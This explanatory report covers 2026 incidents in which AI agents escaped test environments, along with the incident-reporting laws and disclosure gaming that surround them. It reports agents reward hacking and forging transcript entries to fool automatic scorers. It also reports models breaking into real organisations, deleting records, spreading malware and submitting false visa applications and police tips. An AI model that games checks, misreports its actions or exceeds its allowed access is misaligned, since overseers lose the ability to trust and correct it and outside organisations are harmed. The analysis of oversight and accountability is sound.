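OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine its records. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes two main sources: a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, each with the agent's raw chain of thought.

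With these records, METR could trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and their reasoning suggested that they hoped to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. From the action logs alone, METR might have concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

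METR needed three visits to get most of the relevant records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in its draft reports that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, most of which were missing from the first set. METR estimates that it received a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the period.

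The transcripts were not fully reliable. Agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. The agents seemed to be trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than human investigators. A hash chain would not have caught the false entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

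OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of OpenAI's systems to change or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had regularly posted hashes of the board somewhere the agents could not reach, investigators could have checked the copy for tampering.

METR's three-person team could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so it gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These AI analysts made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to notice, including overlooking a large amount of data for one chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and one did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the AI analysts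 lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation. METR could look at events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own computers. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. That excluded much of what a regulator would most want to know, including why staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

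OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR says that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions.

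A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after a plane crash. The comparison is fair because METR never had custody of the evidence. It had to ask OpenAI for each set of records and could not search the company's systems directly. Even so, METR's report includes findings that OpenAI had little reason to volunteer, such as the false entries in its transcripts.

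### Anthropic searches its own logs

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident happened in April (Willison, 2026), so the evidence had gone unexamined for about three months.

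The test instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. A company that has lost records needs to learn of the deletion quickly, while it may still have an earlier backup.

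In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for an investigation by METR when it discovered that its first search had missed some runs. Among them was a fourth incident, from January. METR had not yet read anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic had told all the affected organisations by the time it published these results in September.

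Anthropic also had to correct its July report, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had, to varying degrees, played down evidence that their surroundings were real and behaved recklessly. It now thinks it gave too much weight to the models' accounts of what they believed. But the early report contained what affected organisations needed most, and Anthropic could refine the explanation later. OpenAI could have handled the Medicare case the same way, with a short warning in August and a full account in September.

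Anthropic published the transcript of the most serious incident, so other researchers can test Anthropic's interpretation. It also agreed to broader terms with METR than OpenAI had. The investigation was to last at least eight weeks, cover transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and let employees share confidential information.

Both companies have tried to shorten the time that dangerous activity goes unnoticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test before it happens and alerts a person. Anthropic tested several other monitors on the old incidents. One that read the models' chains of thought would have missed the malicious software because it also accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation.

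### The cases nobody can count

The table includes only intrusions that somebody found and made public. The German wiki is included because reporters uncovered the incident. After Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked the site, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

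There are certainly more incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, though some may not involve outside systems. California's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times also suggests that the public knows of only a minority of incidents.

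Several of the known cases were discovered because of earlier ones. The Hugging Face break-in prompted the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's first search. If Hugging Face's alarms had failed and the agents had left OpenAI's own computers alone, the evidence of most of these incidents might still be unread in the two companies' logs. Anthropic's response is good evidence that publication leads other companies to search, although it comes from a single chain of events.

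Like crash reports from driverless cars, the table can't show whose products are most dangerous, because a company that searches its own records, as Anthropic did, will have more incidents to report. It also can't show how long intrusions usually stay hidden, because those that take longest to discover haven't been found yet. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all intrusions are discovered after two months and half after twelve. Six months after a group of intrusions in June, an observer would know only about the half discovered early and would conclude that discovery takes two months, when the average is seven.

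## What do incident-reporting rules keep private, and what do they make public?

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves whom to tell about these intrusions, and when. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an AI agent has broken out of its test environment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that a Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

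Several governments now require or request incident reports. The binding rules cover only severe incidents, and most of the resulting reports are confidential. The broader rules are voluntary or have no clear penalty. None of the new AI rules gives affected people or organisations an enforceable right to be notified.

### What California's SB 53 makes public

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

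A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a serious cyberattack on its own or evading human control. The framework must also describe how the company protects its models from theft and tampering, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Readers learn what the company plans to do, but not what happened in any particular test.

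The developer may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, unlike the doctors who searched the FDA's public database for stapler injuries. An investigator can later compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

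### What California keeps confidential

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

The law doesn't require the developer to attach logs or name the organisations affected. Officials who receive only a short statement are in the same position as those who read Cruise's first written reports, which left out the dragging. But the developer may amend its report when it learns more, so it doesn't need to finish its investigation before reporting. In the Medicare case, OpenAI tried to finish its investigation first.

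If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law leaves it to that authority to warn the people in danger.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, usually every three months. These summaries could give officials some warning about models that the public has never seen. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

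Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review reports from developers, but the law says only that it "may" review those from the public. A company that found an unknown AI agent in its systems could file a report with no assurance that anyone would read it.

California's public records law normally lets people request government documents, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from developers' employees. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law doesn't list affected organisations among the recipients, so a hacked company could have no right to read a report about the attack and may not know the report exists.

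This confidentiality keeps journalists and competitors from reading a report, but the reporting section contains no safe harbour. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a good report may explain what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Those details would help a prosecutor as well as other developers trying to prevent the next incident.

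### The first annual summary

The public will get some information from the Office of Emergency Services' annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary is due to the legislature and the governor on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office must anonymise and combine the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

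The first summary may contain very little. According to Fischer and Presta, no known breakout had clearly met the reporting threshold as of late November 2026. If the summary gives a total of zero, readers could easily conclude that developers had few problems that year, although California itself alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The office could prevent this misunderstanding by printing the definition of a critical safety incident next to the total.

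Anonymity would also be hard to preserve if the office reviewed only one incident and newspapers had already covered it. If the office removed enough detail to disguise the incident, other developers would learn almost nothing.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four categories:

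- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

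A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

OpenAI did lose control of its models, but nobody died or was injured as a result, and nothing suggests that the damage came close to $1 billion. The fourth category is harder to rule out, because METR found that agents had put false entries in their transcripts. But METR thought the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI could argue that the false entries were not an attempt to get around its monitoring and did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. In most cases the developer will make that judgement alone, because only the developer has the transcripts.

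Loss of control triggers a report only after somebody gets hurt. If aviation had used the same test in 1974, officials would have received a report about the crash of TWA Flight 514 but not about the United crew's near miss.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the gap on California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but a month after the break-in became public it asked California to strengthen the law. It wants the state to set stronger cybersecurity requirements and to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for signs of serious incidents, such as breaking into computers or accessing confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports one expert's view that these changes could protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors may struggle to pay for the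 safeguards. OpenAI says its own safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this proposal, but this kind of monitoring might have revealed the Medicare intrusion much sooner. However, if the reporting threshold stayed the same, a developer that detected a similar intrusion within an hour would still not have to report it. The state would have required a better private audit trail without giving outsiders more information.

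### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and Illinois also requires independent audits. But Fischer and Presta note that both laws define incidents in essentially the same way as California's, so they will mostly produce faster reports of incidents that have rarely, if ever, happened.

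In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrote to Services Australia 29 days after documenting the intrusion. Under a rule with a lower threshold that also covered notice to affected parties, a 15-day deadline would have brought the warning forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by nearly four.

Neither deadline would have shortened the eight weeks between the intrusion and its discovery. The same limitation applies to another Anthropic incident, in which one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, according to Hoefer, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew what had happened. Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline and still left the police with a false tip for more than two months.

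A deadline that starts at discovery is also least demanding for a company that rarely examines its logs. To address this, regulators could set a separate standard for how quickly a developer should detect an intrusion.

### The European dispute over "serious incidents"

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act separately requires reports of incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

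OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Reporting to a regulator that can question and penalise the company comes much closer to accountability, in Bovens's sense, than reporting to one that only files the report away.

Fischer and Presta report that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office at all. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. On a narrow reading, breaking into a company's computers and taking credentials causes none of these. The European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines, but these are not binding.

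The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy. A stolen credential may cause no visible harm for months, and a report made only then comes too late to help. But a company deciding whether to report needs to know what the law requires, and a court could side with the narrow reading. OpenAI's case may not settle the question because OpenAI reported, and a developer that had a similar break-in and told nobody would be a harder test.

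Even if the broader reading prevails, the report would go to the AI Office. This rule would not entitle Hugging Face to a notice or a copy.

### The voluntary federal guidance

The US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA used a much broader definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance they published on 16 October 2026. Under this definition, a control incident need not injure anyone, and its effects "may or may not affect an external party". The examples go beyond hacking and include an agent that makes unauthorised payments, contacts outsiders or operates physical equipment. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May would probably count, so staff following the guidance could have reported them two months before the attack.

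The guidance also covers near misses, such as an agent that a monitor stops just before it leaves its test environment. Hoefer argues that such reports can show which controls repeatedly come close to failing and which safeguards catch the problem. They can also show which behaviour looks alarming in a test but rarely leads to harm, which would help regulators avoid overreacting to a single strange case.

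According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), the guidance is meant especially for unreleased models and those running with reduced safeguards, as in the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders know least about these models.

The guidance has separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers, explain why it helps to separate the first two. A report to the government usually goes one way, after the event and within a fixed period. Containing an incident happens in real time and requires information to move in several directions between the developer and the affected parties. For example, a company whose passwords an agent has stolen has questions to ask and may hold half of the evidence, as Hugging Face did.

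The guidance also advises developers to create channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. These could help a company that suspects a particular developer's agent was involved in an incident but can't reach anyone who can check the logs.

All of this guidance is voluntary, so an affected company can't demand that a developer follow it. Parnes (2026) argues in a December opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Each developer is also supposed to set its own criteria for incident severity, and the agencies list severity scores as future work. Until there is a common scale, two developers could treat the same event differently, and outsiders may be unable to check a private threshold like the one OpenAI applied in Australia.

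Which company should act is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists coordination and responsibilities across developers, deployers and users as work still to be done. When Dana's agent moved Sam's flight, the model's developer did not know Sam existed. Dana's employer knew him and held the log, and the airline had his contact details. Each could reasonably have expected one of the others to tell him.

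SB 53 could make some federal guidance binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer could then choose to follow that document instead of the state's standards, but would violate SB 53 if it then failed to follow it. The federal document need not require any report to California, so the state might enforce a rule under which only the federal government receives the information. California's annual summary could then contain even less.

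### The White House demand

The White House had made a much blunter demand a week before the guidance appeared. In late September 2026, Anthropic discovered that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October.

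The next day, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The full statement, reproduced in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), added that this was "not optional". The task force also told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". This expectation goes further than any of the laws because it includes disclosure to the affected parties.

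The demand is strongly worded, but the task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its statement did not define "incident" or "immediately", or mention a penalty. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

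The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. At the same meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The officials did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

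The planned system and the federal guidance cover different events. A jailbreak, in which a person tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, would interest Michael's office but would not usually be a control incident under the guidance, because somebody instructed the model to misbehave. A developer may need to classify an event before it knows which officials to tell, and it often can't classify the event until it has examined the logs.

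The government can still pressure companies without a new law. Emil Michael has said he would use measures including export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A developer that could lose foreign customers has a strong reason to report. But such a threat leaves officials free to punish one company and excuse another, and it gives foreign agencies and small businesses no way to insist on being notified.

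The administration also relies on an accord that Trump signed in late September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". These measures mainly improve what a company knows about itself. They could help it notice an intrusion sooner, but others would still depend on the company to tell them.

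In November, the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company, and its news page is weak evidence for such a large change. If the article is right, the administration is moving towards a safe harbour. States and injured people could still sue even if federal agencies were lenient, so companies would still have some reason to word their reports cautiously.

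### What data-breach law adds

Affected people have the clearest right to notice under laws that aren't specific to AI. All 50 US states require companies to notify individuals about security breaches that expose certain types of personal information (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Some states also require notice to regulators, and federal laws add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance.

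One of Anthropic's models downloaded a company's user data in bulk. If the data included the types of information these laws protect, the users would have a right to be told, whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

The company whose data the intruder took generally has to notify its users, but it can do so only once it knows about the breach. If the developer waits a month to share the evidence in its logs, those notices may also be a month late. Hugging Face found its own intruders, but many smaller organisations would not.

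Europe's General Data Protection Regulation covers the unlawful destruction or alteration of personal data as well as its exposure, so it may apply when an agent deletes customer records. The organisation responsible for the data normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, and must tell individuals without undue delay if the breach puts them at high risk.

Many of the incidents in 2026 fall outside these laws because nobody's personal information leaked. The Medicare portal held only totals. The visa applications and the false tip put invented information into government systems without extracting any data. Sam has no right to a notice either, because the agent had permission to change bookings, exposed none of his data, and caused him no injury that would concern a safety regulator.

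US securities rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But an incident that ruins one small business may be immaterial to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or industry-specific rule.

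The table sets out these duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who must be told | What they must be told | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, safety framework | The public | How a large developer manages catastrophic risk, with permitted redactions | Already in force |
| California SB 53, critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, any link to internal use | 15 days after discovery |
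| California SB 53, imminent danger to life | Police or another appropriate authority | The incident | 24 hours after discovery |
| California SB 53, internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Usually every three months |
| California SB 53, annual summary | Legislature and governor | Anonymised, combined information about incidents | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
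| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | State officials | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours, from the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| US federal guidance (voluntary) | Affected parties, government and the public | Control incidents and near misses, depending on severity | No binding deadline |
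| White House demand (no stated penalty) | Government, affected parties and the public | Incidents involving a company's models | "Immediately" |
| US state data-breach laws | Affected individuals, and regulators in some states | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies by state |
| EU data protection law | Regulator, and individuals at high risk | Exposure, loss or alteration of personal data | 72 hours for the regulator; without undue delay for individuals |
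| US securities rules, public companies | Investors and the public | Material cybersecurity incidents | Four business days after deciding the incident is material |

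## How do organisations game record-keeping and disclosure duties?

A company that must report AI incidents usually decides for itself which incidents qualify. Most record-keeping and disclosure duties leave similar room for judgement, so an organisation can satisfy the wording of a rule while withholding what the rule was meant to reveal.

The new incident-reporting laws are too recent to have produced much evidence of how companies respond. Better evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring software, a public register of AI systems in Canada and a survey of people who work with automated systems. In each case, some gaps in the information look deliberate, while others probably come from unclear rules or staff shortages.

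### Deciding that the law doesn't apply

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, the results are public and candidates have received notice, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

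The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the software's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, while the other does the reverse. The first needs an audit and the second probably doesn't, but an applicant can't see either employer's weights.

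For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The team found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have emailed their notices to people after they applied, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply. Some may never have heard of the law or still have been looking for an auditor. Others may have hidden the audit deep in their websites or decided not to post it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer with a missing document has broken the law.

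Consumer Reports emailed employers on the researchers' behalf to ask what the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders could not check those answers, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge them. One employer had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them from the law.

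### Publishing the good results

The audits report an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, their selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies use the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests a hiring method may be discriminatory.

Local Law 144 doesn't forbid low ratios, but publishing one could help someone sue the employer under other laws. The penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more. An employer whose audit shows low ratios may therefore decide that breaking the disclosure law is safer than publishing them.

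Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. This is good evidence that some employers publish selectively, but nobody outside the auditing firms can count the missing reports.

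A larger study suggests that the selection is far from complete. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in total. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers had evidently published an unflattering figure. Each audit contains many ratios, so low ratios could still be rare overall.

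Missing data can make the published ratios look more certain than they are. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors leave such people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are missing the information, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

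s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the published ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 140, or about 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.21. Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. Applicants may withhold this information, so the gaps aren't evidence of bad faith, but an employer with such data doesn't have enough evidence to call its tool unbiased.

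### Meeting the measure without meeting its purpose

For tools that give candidates a score, the law requires auditors to report how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Employers may use a much higher cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio at that stage is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33, a disparity that an accurate audit would still miss.

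The law also allows auditors to use test data when an employer doesn't have enough real applications. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random number generator to fill in applicants' scores, and test data that produced equal selection rates for every group. Such results may be unrelated to how the tool treats real people. Employers can also share an audit based on several companies' pooled data, so the published figures may cover few or none of an employer's own applicants.

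Some errors look more like confusion than gaming. Auditors are supposed to divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. Auditors had interpreted the comparison in different ways. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires its disclosure.

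Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old results. They may simply have been updating a page, but anyone who hadn't saved a copy could no longer check whether the audited tool had improved.

Outside researchers have also scored AI developers on transparency. Islam and Zaman found that scores fell more often than they rose between successive releases, which suggests that developers aren't writing documents mainly to score well. Developers may gain too little from a high score to make the effort.

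### What the regulator missed

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the city's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

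DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but complaints often didn't reach it. When the comptroller's staff tested the system by phoning the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers broke the law.

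DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Its review of 32 companies covered only those that had published an audit, so it could not have caught an employer that wrongly decided the law didn't apply.

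The city has since given DCWP more money and staff and a new research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. If DCWP now enforces Local Law 144 more strictly, researchers could repeat the 2023 search. A sharp rise in published audits would suggest that many employers had been ignoring the law because they didn't expect to be caught.

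### Gaps in Canada's register

Government disclosures can also be thin, even though government bodies don't usually face shareholder lawsuits or competition from rivals. In November 2025 Canada's federal government published a register of the AI systems it uses or is developing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Only 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies appeared in the register, and about 86% of the systems were for government employees rather than the public.

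Almost a quarter of the register's entries did not specify what data the system used. Others gave only vague descriptions, such as "internal documents". One of the most consequential systems helps border officers flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry includes very little about how officers review its matches. A traveller can't tell from the entry whether a match leads to a routine check or a long interview.

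Leaving out a system's name can also hide the system. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to process visa applications, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues found no entry under that name. Readers can't tell whether the department left the tool out or described it in other words.

Much of this probably results from the form's design. Das and colleagues list fields for a system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results, but none for staff training or error rates. A department could answer every question honestly and still leave out what an affected person most needs to know. The government also meant the register to help departments avoid duplicating one another's work, which may explain why so many entries emphasise efficiency. Leaving the data field blank is harder to excuse, though staff could as easily have been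 busy as trying to hide something.

New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). When the state comptroller criticised the city's oversight of AI, a spokesperson replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That number doesn't show how many tools are missing from the list, though the list may well be improving.

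### Records that change before the audit

Private records are harder to study because outsiders rarely see them. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use automated systems at work. The title refers to an organisation changing its work to produce the records an overseer wants.

Of the 100 respondents, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. For example, some employees became more careful about documenting their work.

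23 respondents said employees had resisted or tried to evade record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit, so an auditor would have seen complete and orderly records that were false.

Employees may have good reasons to resist. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". If Dana's manager penalised approvals as quick as her four-second one, she could wait thirty seconds before clicking without reading any more. The log would look better, but an investigator would lose a useful warning sign.

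Record-keeping can also cause important matters to go unrecorded. Chappidi and colleagues warn that breaking work into units that a computer can track leaves out whatever doesn't fit, and that employees may avoid activities that the system records. An engineer with doubts about a model's release might raise them by phone instead of on the approval form, so the log would contain the approval but not the doubts.

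Too much data is also a problem. Chappidi and colleagues cite research in which mobile apps produced gigabytes of audit data within minutes. In their survey, 16% of respondents said that their organisation had found problems in its records, including missing details and irrelevant material. A company could deliberately hide evidence by handing over everything and leaving the investigator to search through it, though the survey doesn't show that anyone did.

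These results are only a rough guide to AI developers. The respondents came from an online survey platform, most had five years' experience or less, and each described an organisation that the researchers could not inspect. Pushing back could also mean complaining openly rather than falsifying a record.

### Telling bad faith from confusion

An employer that pays for an audit, sees a low ratio and withholds the report probably means to avoid scrutiny, as does an employee who alters figures for an audit and then changes them back. An auditor who divides by the wrong group's selection rate has more likely misread the rule. When a government department leaves a field blank, the person filling in the form may not have had the answer.

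A regulator can often tell these cases apart by explaining the duty clearly, setting a deadline and seeing who corrects the problem. It can also compare what an organisation tells different audiences. If an employer tells investors that AI chooses whom it interviews, but tells the city that the software plays only a minor part, the employer needs to explain the discrepancy.

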